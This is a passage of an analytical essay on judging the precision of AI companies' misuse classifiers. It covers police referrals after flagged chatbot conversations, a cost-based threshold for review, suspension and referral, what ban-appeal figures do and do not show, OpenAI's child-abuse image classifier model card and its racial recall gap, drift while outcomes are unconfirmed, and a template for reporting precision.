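Missed cases do at least as much harm as false positives, but they are harder to see because the victims seldom know that a classifier could have helped them. In one of the Texas cases that Lugo-Graulich's team studied, a violent man took everything a woman earned. Abuse like this continues while nobody notices the ad. Four of Brown's interviewees saw some benefit in the tools, and one said software could do in minutes what takes an officer hours, which might let the police help more people.

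The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the clearest example for AI companies of the harm that can follow when a flagged user is not reported. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities before deciding against it, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Five of the eight people killed were students aged 12 or 13, AP reported, and about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

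OpenAI's bar for telling the police may have been too high, but a single case chosen for its terrible outcome can't establish that. We would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025, and what the police could have done. The shooter already had a history of mental health contacts with the police.

Suppose 1,000 accounts had looked as worrying as this one and only one owner went on to attack anybody. Reporting all of them would have meant 999 wrong referrals. If each wrong referral had led to a short police visit, many people would accept that to save eight lives, provided the one correct referral would have prevented the attack. Reporting them all would be much harder to defend if each one had led to weeks in jail for an innocent person.

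### What police referrals have led to

OpenAI has since made it easier for a case to qualify for referral. O'Leary told the Canadian government that a case can now qualify without the user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police and to periodically reassess its automated systems' thresholds for violence.

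OpenAI made roughly 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but without a baseline, nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the new criteria made. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and, as Rijo notes, supported this with links to two news reports. Two cases that the company chose are little evidence about the rest.

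One of the two concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, he spent almost two months writing to ChatGPT about killing people, and police believe he planned to murder his eight-year-old son by June 20. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on June 19. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. A police official said everything the platform had reported was confirmed.

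The man denies that he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on contact with the boy. In September prosecutors had still not charged him. The referral may have saved a child's life if the police are right, but if the lawyer is right, an innocent man was detained and barred from contact with his son, so a careful validator would record the case as unresolved.

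A case in Florida had a clearer outcome. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. He described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty, and the court gave him eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned a gun. The plea is strong evidence that he committed an offence, but it doesn't show whether he would have killed her.

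In Anthropic's best-documented referral, police searched a man's home for explosives and found nothing. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, a man in South Korea grew annoyed with Claude's answers and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic gave the message and the man's details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers searched his home on December 2 while a tactical unit stood by, then closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). The man said he had been swearing as a joke.

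The flag was correct if the classifier was meant to detect written threats, but wrong if it was meant to detect planned bombings. The police visited eight days after the message, which would have been slow for an imminent attack. Such delays reduce the benefit of a correct referral but not the harm of a wrong one.

These cases also show that the harm from a police referral varies widely. The man in Korea had an unpleasant morning, whereas the farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody. If 999 innocent people were each jailed for that long, they would spend a total of about 148 years in jail.

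### Deriving the threshold

A company can turn this comparison into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is real. Let *B* be the loss that the company avoids by acting on a real case, and *C* the cost of acting on a case that isn't real. Acting avoids a loss of *B* with probability *p* and causes a cost of *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it does more good than harm if

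*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Doctors call this the treatment threshold, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975 as a way to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

Suppose that an unnecessary human review costs one unit, including the reviewer's time and the user's loss of privacy, and that acting on a real case avoids a loss of 20 units. The other costs here are also invented:

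| Action | *C* | *B* | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Suspending the account | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Police referral | 50 | 20 | 71% |

The same flag can therefore justify one action but not another. A flag with a 40% chance of being right is well worth a reviewer's time and barely justifies a suspension, but the company shouldn't send it to the police.

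The referral bar depends heavily on *B*. If a correct referral would avoid a loss of 1,000 units, because people would otherwise die, the bar falls from 71% to 5%. But *B* includes only the loss that acting avoids, not the whole loss that the offender would cause. If the police prevent only one in ten of these attacks, *B* is 100 and the bar is 33%. A company that has already banned the user should count only the loss that the ban doesn't prevent. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the ban could have left nearly all of the loss unprevented, since the shooter had a second account and didn't need ChatGPT to carry out the attack.

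Some actions fall between a ban and a referral. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when their teenager breaks its rules on violence. A mistaken notification is usually much less harmful than a police visit, but it could be worse in a violent home.

### One precision requirement for each action

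Under this rule, a company can't set one precision target for a classifier used for several actions. It needs to set a target for each action and measure precision separately among the cases that reach review, suspension and referral.

Average precision can also hide bad decisions. Suppose a company refers 100 users, half with a 95% chance of being dangerous and half with a 50% chance. The average is 72.5%, just above the 71% bar, but the company should not have referred the users with a 50% chance. It should look at precision among the cases that only just qualified, because a change in the threshold affects those cases first.

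Human review can make a weak flag reliable enough to meet a stricter threshold, but only if the reviewers seldom make mistakes. If 100 flags each have a 5% chance of being real, and reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases and clear 95% of the innocent ones, they would confirm an average of 4.5 real cases and 4.75 innocent ones. A confirmed case would then have only a 49% chance of being real. To raise that to 71%, the reviewers would have to clear about 98% of the innocent cases. A company that refers every case its reviewers confirm may be reporting many more innocent people than it realises.

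A rough estimate of precision is often enough to choose an action. In the earlier example with 80 unresolved flags out of 200, precision was between 15% and 55%, before sampling error. That whole range is above the 5% bar for review and below the 71% bar for a referral. It includes the 33% bar for suspension, so only that decision would justify the work of resolving more flags.

Companies can't always set their own probability threshold for reporting misuse. US companies, for example, are legally required to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. They can still decide how carefully to check a flag before closing the user's account.

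### Objections to pricing these harms

Many people will object that nobody can express a dead child and a wrongful arrest in the same units. The rule asks for less than that, because only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters. A company that acts above a threshold *t* is behaving as if

*C* / *B* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

If a company refers users to the police whenever the probability of danger exceeds 20%, it is treating a wrong referral as a quarter as bad as the loss that a correct one prevents. OpenAI describes its threshold as an "imminent and credible risk" without stating a ratio, but its reviewers still have to decide which cases qualify, and each decision implies a ratio. Stating the ratio explicitly lets other people challenge it.

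Someone may still object that innocent people have a right not to be reported on a statistical guess, however large the benefit to others. If *B* were 10,000 and *C* were 50, the rule would permit a referral at a probability of 0.5%, so 199 out of 200 such referrals could be wrong. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can add a minimum standard of evidence, such as a specific threat against an identifiable person, and apply the rule only to cases that meet it. Some real attackers would then go unreported, and a company that adopts such a minimum should admit this in advance.

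The company that chooses these numbers has a conflict of interest. It doesn't spend 54 days in jail if it makes a mistake, so it has little reason to set *C* high enough. After a well-publicised tragedy, concern about lawsuits and its reputation also pushes *B* upwards. Developers of trafficking tools have a similar conflict. Eleven of Brown's 21 interviewees questioned why people were building them, and mentioned money and professional recognition as possible motives. One thought the tools might be worthwhile for the police, since they bring jobs and funding, but not for sex workers. Companies and researchers could ask the people who would be harmed by errors to help set the costs, including trafficking victims, families of people killed in attacks, sex workers and wrongly banned users.

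Some harms also don't belong to any particular flag. If sex workers take down their ads because they fear a classifier, they lose income and a way to screen clients even if the classifier never flags them. People with violent thoughts may stop discussing them with a chatbot that might have talked them down or directed them to help. The threshold rule leaves all of this out. A company should therefore also ask whether the whole system does more good than harm:

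(real cases acted on × *B*) − (innocent cases acted on × *C*) − harm to everyone else > 0

A system can fail this test even if every decision satisfies the rule. For example, if a tool prevents 300 units of loss but does 100 units of harm to innocent people and 250 to everyone else, it would be better to turn it off. Changing the threshold would help only if it also reduced the harm to everyone else.

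The values of *B* and *C* can also change with the number of flags. A police unit that receives three referrals a week can investigate each one properly. If it receives 300, it will probably miss real threats among them and treat innocent people more hastily. Lowering the threshold could therefore prevent fewer attacks, even if it flags more attackers.

The rule is still useful despite these objections, but they suggest applying it with a range of values for *C*. If a referral is justified whether *C* is 20 or 200, the disagreement over its value doesn't matter for that case. If the answer changes within that range, people ought to debate the decision openly.

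### What appeals reveal about wrong bans

Appeals are an imperfect way to count false positives, even though wrongly banned users have a reason to come forward. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. That is 10.6% of appeals but only 0.4% of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the same period.

Neither percentage measures the share of bans that were wrong, but a critic could cite the first as if it did, and the company could cite the second the same way.

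The 0.4% would be correct only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. The number of appeals was equal to just 3.5% of the number of bans. A wrongly banned user might open another account, switch to a rival chatbot or assume that an appeal is pointless. The published totals are compatible with very different shares of wrong bans:

| Share of bans that were wrong | Wrongly banned accounts | Share of them that appealed and won |
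|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 42,000 | 100% |
| 1% | 114,000 | 37% |
| 5% | 570,000 | 7% |
| 10.6% | 1.2 million | 3.5% |

The 10.6% would be correct if people who appealed were as likely to be innocent as those who didn't. Innocent users probably appeal more often, because a fraudster with hundreds of accounts can abandon the banned ones. In that case, 10.6% is too high. But some groups of innocent users may rarely appeal, for example because they don't know they can.

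Both percentages also assume that appeal reviewers are always right. If Anthropic had never banned an innocent user but reviewers wrongly restored 5% of the accounts that appealed, 398,000 appeals would still produce about 20,000 overturned bans. Reviewers can also uphold a wrong ban, especially if they read the same conversation that misled the first reviewer. Google rejected the San Francisco father's appeal and kept his account closed even after the police had cleared him.

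The bans also include those for breaking Anthropic's rules on which regions may use Claude. A mistake about a user's country is a false positive for a location check and doesn't measure how well the company can recognise fraud. If 10 million of the 11.4 million bans were regional and half of the overturned bans were for misuse, then 21,000 of 1.4 million misuse bans would have been overturned, or 1.5%, about four times the rate for all bans.

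The share of appeals that succeeded was reportedly about 3% in each half of 2025, so it more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people, but it could also have become more lenient in reviewing appeals, made it easier to appeal, or started banning accounts for different reasons. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean few wrongful bans either, since a company that rejected every appeal would have a rate of zero.

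Appeals data would be much more informative if Anthropic published it by reason for the ban. Anthropic could also review a random sample of unappealed bans by the same standard it uses for appeals. If reviewers overturned 10 out of 200, an estimated 550,000 of the 11 million unappealed bans would be wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 300,000 to 990,000. Even the low end would be about seven times the number of wrong bans found through appeals.

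## Reporting precision so that others can judge it

Outsiders can't repeat a company's reviews of private conversations, so what they can learn about a classifier depends on what the company publishes. Developers of AI models often publish a model card, a short document describing what the model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) pointed out that model cards had become normal elsewhere in AI, but not for models that detect child sexual abuse material, grooming or self-harm.

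### OpenAI's image classifier

On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, including images that match nothing in existing databases. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST isn't a neutral judge, because one of its free safety tools offered the new classifier from the first day.

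This should be one of the easier classifiers to validate, because a trained reviewer can often tell whether a flag is correct by looking at the image. NCMEC also helped OpenAI train and evaluate the model on material from past cases, and few developers of fraud classifiers have comparable help.

OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on images it had held out of training, and online, on images users had uploaded. It breaks down the offline results, which cover photographs and AI-generated images, by estimated age, race and sex. According to ROOST, the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. A platform that runs the classifier on video frames can't assume that the published results apply.

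The card also explains why precision on held-out images can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. One reason is the base rate, since a test set built from past cases contains a much higher proportion of abuse than ordinary uploads do.

Precision also depends on the order in which a company runs its tools. Suppose a classifier flags 100 images, of which 60 show abuse, and 30 of those 60 are already in a database of known material. If the company runs hash matching first and removes those 30, the classifier flags only the other 70, of which 30 show abuse. Its precision falls from 60% to 43%, although the classifier is the same. Anyone reporting precision should therefore state which other tools had already screened the items.

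### What "48% fewer flags" means

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that replacing its existing tool with the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48% but still find roughly the same number of abusive ones, making a flagged image about twice as likely to show abuse. The images had been uploaded to ChatGPT, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), and other services may see different results.

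The second claim follows from the first. If the old tool raised 100 flags, the new one would raise 52. With the same number of real cases among them, precision is multiplied by

1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9

So the two claims agree, but they count as one piece of evidence. They also give no absolute precision, and very different classifiers would fit them:

| Old precision | New precision | False flags per 100 old flags |
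|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 99 falls to 51 |
| 10% | 19% | 90 falls to 42 |
| 25% | 48% | 75 falls to 27 |
| 50% | 96% | 50 falls to 2 |

The old precision can't have been much above 52%, or the new one would exceed 100%, but the headline is consistent with any lower value. In the first row, reviewers still look at about 50 innocent images for each abusive one, while in the last row they see almost no innocent images.

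The comparison doesn't measure recall either. If both tools found the same number of abusive images, their recall is about equal, but it could be 30% or 95%. It would help to know how many images both tools found. If each tool found 100 abusive images and 80 of those were found by both, there were at least 120 abusive images, so neither tool's recall could be above 83%.

"Roughly the same number" also needs a figure. If the new classifier found only 950 abusive images for every 1,000 that the old tool found, precision would still rise by a factor of 1.8, which most people would call about double.

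The headline result also depends on the choice of threshold. OpenAI compared the tools at thresholds where both find the same number of abuse cases, so the whole improvement appears as less work for reviewers, who also see fewer private photographs of innocent people. If OpenAI had compared them at an equal number of flags, the new classifier would probably have found more abuse. Either choice is reasonable, but a platform with spare reviewers might prefer the second. To choose, it needs to know precision and recall at several thresholds. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card gives substantial detail on this trade-off.

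### Three partners and three measures

Three companies tried the classifier before its release: fal, which hosts AI image and video models, invideo AI, which makes a video generator, and SafetyKit, which sells moderation software. Newsroom America lists a result from each:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
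| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to one action |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one type of material |

Precision could differ this much between fal (72%) and invideo AI (25%) even if the classifier works equally well on both. The 72% covers only high-confidence flags, which normally have higher precision, and the two platforms have different users. If everything else were equal, a base rate about eight times as high would be enough to raise precision from 25% to 72%.

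Confirmation also meant different things at the two companies. A reviewer at fal judged an image, whereas invideo AI decided whether to ban a user. A company might not ban someone who uploaded a real abuse image by accident, and it might ban someone for an image that breaks its rules but isn't illegal. The ban rate could therefore be lower or higher than the precision.

A classifier's precision can be much higher for images than for the people suspected of posting them. Wilde (2026) reports in *One Law, Two Problems* that in 2024 prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Somebody had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. If the detectors classified the images correctly, a platform could have reported a precision near 100% for these flags even though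 prosecutors confirmed none of the suspects.

The partners' percentages would also be more useful with counts. Confirming 18 of 25 flags and confirming 720 of 1,000 both give 72%, but the 95% interval is 52% to 86% for the first and 69% to 75% for the second.

### Results by group

In the most troubling result in the card, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed 39% of the images tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times the miss rate of 10% to 15% for the other groups.

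Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the group was very small. Even if only 31 of the test images had been tagged as Black, the interval around 61.3% would run from 44% to 76%, entirely below the lowest figure for any other group.

The gap could have several causes. OpenAI depends on datasets from other organisations, and these may contain too few images of Black children. The images with this tag may also be harder to classify for another reason, such as more of them showing very young children. Comparing the groups within each age band would help separate these explanations. Rodriguez and colleagues add that American racial categories don't measure what a person looks like, so the tags are a proxy for whatever visual feature causes the problem.

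Overall precision could not have revealed this, because it counts only the images that the classifier flags, not the ones it misses. Overall recall can hide it too. If a tenth of the images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, its overall recall would still be 84%.

A company should publish both recall and the false-positive rate for each group. A classifier may give one group lower scores across the board, so that it misses more abuse in that group but also wrongly flags fewer of the group's family photographs. A different threshold could help with that. But if the classifier is worse at telling abuse from family photographs in that group, only a better model would help.

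Companies that monitor conversations seldom know a user's race and have good reasons not to guess it, but they do know the language, country, product and account age. Language is especially worth checking because HaloGuard's developers found that their classifier treated Chinese text about the weather as harmful.

### How outsiders received the card

Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card. They argue that it gives organisations what they need to use a child-safety classifier well, and that OpenAI deserves credit for making the racial gap visible. They also expect the company to investigate the causes and show improvement. One of them, Camille François, is ROOST's founding president, but their praise is easier to trust because it appears alongside the most damaging number in the card.

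They also criticize the whole field because other developers don't publish comparable cards, so nobody can tell whether those developers' classifiers treat Black children better or worse. Only one developer has a published gap, because it looked for one and reported the result.

By contrast, OpenAI's own *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives no threshold, base rate or precision for the model behind its free moderation service, which scores text and images for hate, violence, illegal activity and other harms. It does give an area under the precision-recall curve for each of 13 categories of text, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

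Those areas are hard to interpret without the base rate, because random guessing would give an area roughly equal to the share of positives in the test set. The model's 0.747 for advice on illegal acts would be excellent if 1% of the test texts contained such advice, and barely better than guessing if 70% did. The sheet is dated June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests at the model's release in September 2024. Its section on bias reports that synthetic examples had improved an earlier model's average score on hateful content, but it gives no results by group, and the average could improve without the gaps between groups narrowing.

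### Why companies withhold these figures

Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle. If a company publishes a recall of 61% for one group, plaintiffs could use that figure as evidence against it. But keeping the number secret doesn't protect any children, and a company that knew about a gap and hid it could look worse in court than one that disclosed it and tried to fix it.

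A second reason is that offenders could use a list of weaknesses to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that security experts have long rejected relying on secrecy alone, because attackers find the weaknesses anyway. They recommend several layers of protection, so that getting past one isn't enough.

This reply is only partly convincing for misuse classifiers. A software company can often patch a flaw soon after someone publishes it, but a company may need months to improve a classifier in a language where it has few examples. Offenders can probe the classifier themselves, but they risk losing an account with each attempt. The objection is strong against publishing the exact wording that slips through, but much weaker against publishing precision with an interval, which gives a fraudster almost nothing to use. A company can publish the overall figures and show the most sensitive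 weaknesses to auditors and vetted customers.

François and colleagues also describe a "tragedy of first movers". Without a common benchmark, the first company to publish an imperfect result has no competitor's result to compare it with, so every company waits. Companies face little market pressure to publish, because fewer than five classifiers for new abuse material are commercially available and customers can't easily switch.

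They suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC could run a closed evaluation server holding a set of verified images. Developers would submit their models for testing without seeing the data. This would give comparable figures for recall and the false-positive rate, including by group, but each platform would still have to measure its live precision on its own flags. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has started a study of how accurate existing detection tools are.

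A similar server for fraud or planned violence would need conversations whose outcomes banks or police had established. Having experts read transcripts would not be enough on its own, because the server would again measure agreement with experts.

### When a figure expires

A precision figure describes a past period and can go out of date for several reasons. Escort ads are an extreme example. IDTraffickers, the dataset for linking ads by writing style, was published five years after the closure of Backpage, the source of all its ads. Scores from a model trained on it may still be informative about how people write ads, but advertisers have had to move to other sites.

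Updates to the classifier can have the same effect. OpenAI says in its developer guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating. After an upgrade, a rule that sends every conversation scoring above 0.8 to a reviewer could flag a different set of conversations, even with the threshold unchanged.

Changes in behaviour are harder to notice because confirmation comes late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its confirmation the blind period. For card fraud, this period usually lasts days or weeks, until customers notice charges they didn't make. A chatbot company may wait much longer, and for many flags confirmation never comes.

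Three kinds of change can happen during the blind period:

- **The inputs change.** A company launches in Brazil and starts to receive many conversations in Portuguese. It can see this without knowing who is a fraudster.
- **The base rate changes.** Fraudsters move to a rival chatbot. If the base rate halves and nothing else changes, a precision of 60% falls to 43%. The company may notice only that it has fewer flags.
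- **The meaning of the inputs changes.** Fraudsters learn to pose as people who train bank staff to recognise scams. Conversations that used to be innocent are now often fraudulent, but they look the same as before.

To test how well a company could notice such changes, Solozobov altered a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions in known ways, simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without confirmed outcomes, and ran a monitor that combined several indirect signals. The monitor detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only what the inputs meant, which no monitor that uses only inputs could detect.

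Solozobov also scored how adequate the available evidence was for decisions, based on how complete, recent, reliable and representative it was. By day 60 the score was 0.418 when nothing had changed and 0.242 when the meaning of the inputs had changed. These numbers depend on how Solozobov defined the score and simulated the delays, so a company shouldn't adopt them as limits. But evidence loses value even when offenders do nothing new, and it loses value fastest when the meaning of the inputs changes, which the monitor can't detect.

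Some monitoring software estimates precision from the classifier's own scores. If 100 flags have an average score of 0.8, the estimate is that 80 are correct. This works as long as the scores are accurate probabilities. When fraudsters change their methods, the average score may stay at 0.8 while the share of correct flags falls. Solozobov warns that such estimates tend to be too high at these times, when the company most needs accurate ones.

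Late confirmation also makes recent flags look worse than old ones. In this invented example, a company investigates 200 random flags from each of three months and counts how many it has confirmed after a given time:

| Flags from | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 36 | 44 |
| April | 20 | 35 | Too early |
| July | 12 | Too early | Too early |

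A report written in August that divided confirmations by flags would show precision falling from 22% in January to 6% in July. Most of that fall occurs because July's flags have had less time to be confirmed. A fair comparison uses the same column for both months, and the share confirmed within 30 days fell from 10% to 6%. Precision may have declined, or banks may have been slower to reply in the summer.

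A company should give each precision figure an expiry date and list the events that would invalidate it sooner, such as a new model, threshold or policy, or a launch in another country. It should also keep investigating a few randomly chosen flags every month. Monitoring the classifier's inputs takes little effort and can show that a figure is out of date, but a figure may no longer hold even if the monitoring detects no change.

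### A reporting template

The template below covers what an outsider needs to judge a precision figure. Its entries describe an invented classifier that flags fraud on a consumer chatbot.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The person using the account intended to get money by deception, and the flagged conversation helped |
| Population and dates | 20 million consumer accounts active from July 1 to September 30, 2026; business customers excluded |
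| Base rate | Between 0.008% and 0.12% of accounts; the upper end assumes that reviewers recognise fraud when they read it |
| Threshold | A score of 0.90 on version 3 of the model, unchanged throughout the period |
| Flags | 6,000 accounts |
| Sampling | 300 accounts drawn at random from the full log before anyone had read them |
| Confirmation | Two investigators who did not see the score used bank reports, linked websites and account holders' replies; a third settled disagreements |
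| Outcome by November 30 | 96 confirmed, 144 cleared, 60 unresolved (20%) |
| Precision | 32% to 52%, depending on the unresolved accounts; 27% to 58% with sampling error; not corrected for investigators' mistakes |
| Recall | Unknown; the classifier had already flagged 20 of 50 fraudulent accounts that banks and victims reported, but these may not be typical |
| Results by group | Precision of 40% to 53% in English, 30% to 50% in Spanish, 10% to 50% in other languages |
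| Action taken | 2,200 accounts suspended; of the 110 in the sample, investigators confirmed 84, cleared 10 and could not settle 16 |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027, or any earlier change of model, threshold, policy or market |

The lower end of the base rate comes from the flagged accounts, since 27% of 6,000 is about 1,600 fraudulent accounts. For the upper end, reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged accounts and found no fraud, but the classifier could still have missed as many as about 20,000 cases.

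The differences in results between languages may come from the investigators as well as the classifier. The investigators settled 156 of the 180 English accounts in the sample but only 36 of the 60 in languages other than English and Spanish, perhaps because few of them read those languages. Until they settle more of those accounts, nobody can tell whether the classifier is really worse in those languages, and the company should be careful about suspending users who write in them.

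The entry on action is the most important one for users. Precision among suspended accounts was between 76% and 91% before accounting for sampling error, much higher than among all flags, so the reviewers who decide on suspensions are filtering out some false positives. But if the 10 cleared accounts in the sample are representative, the company wrongly suspended about 200 people in three months. It should restore those 10 accounts and look for the others.

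Suppose that ordinary reviewers had also read the same 300 conversations and judged that 285 of them broke the company's fraud policy. The company could truthfully announce "95% precision". Most readers would take this to mean that 95% of the flagged users were fraudsters, even though the company's investigators had cleared almost half of them.

The same claim could come from testing a classifier on a set in which half of the accounts are fraudulent, and that classifier's precision on live accounts could be below 1%. A reader can't tell these two classifiers apart without knowing the target and the population.

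Many companies will not be able to fill in every row, and "unknown" is an acceptable entry. A company with space for only one sentence could write: "Between 27% and 58% of the accounts we flagged for fraud from July to September 2026 belonged to people who intended it, and we don't know how much fraud we missed."
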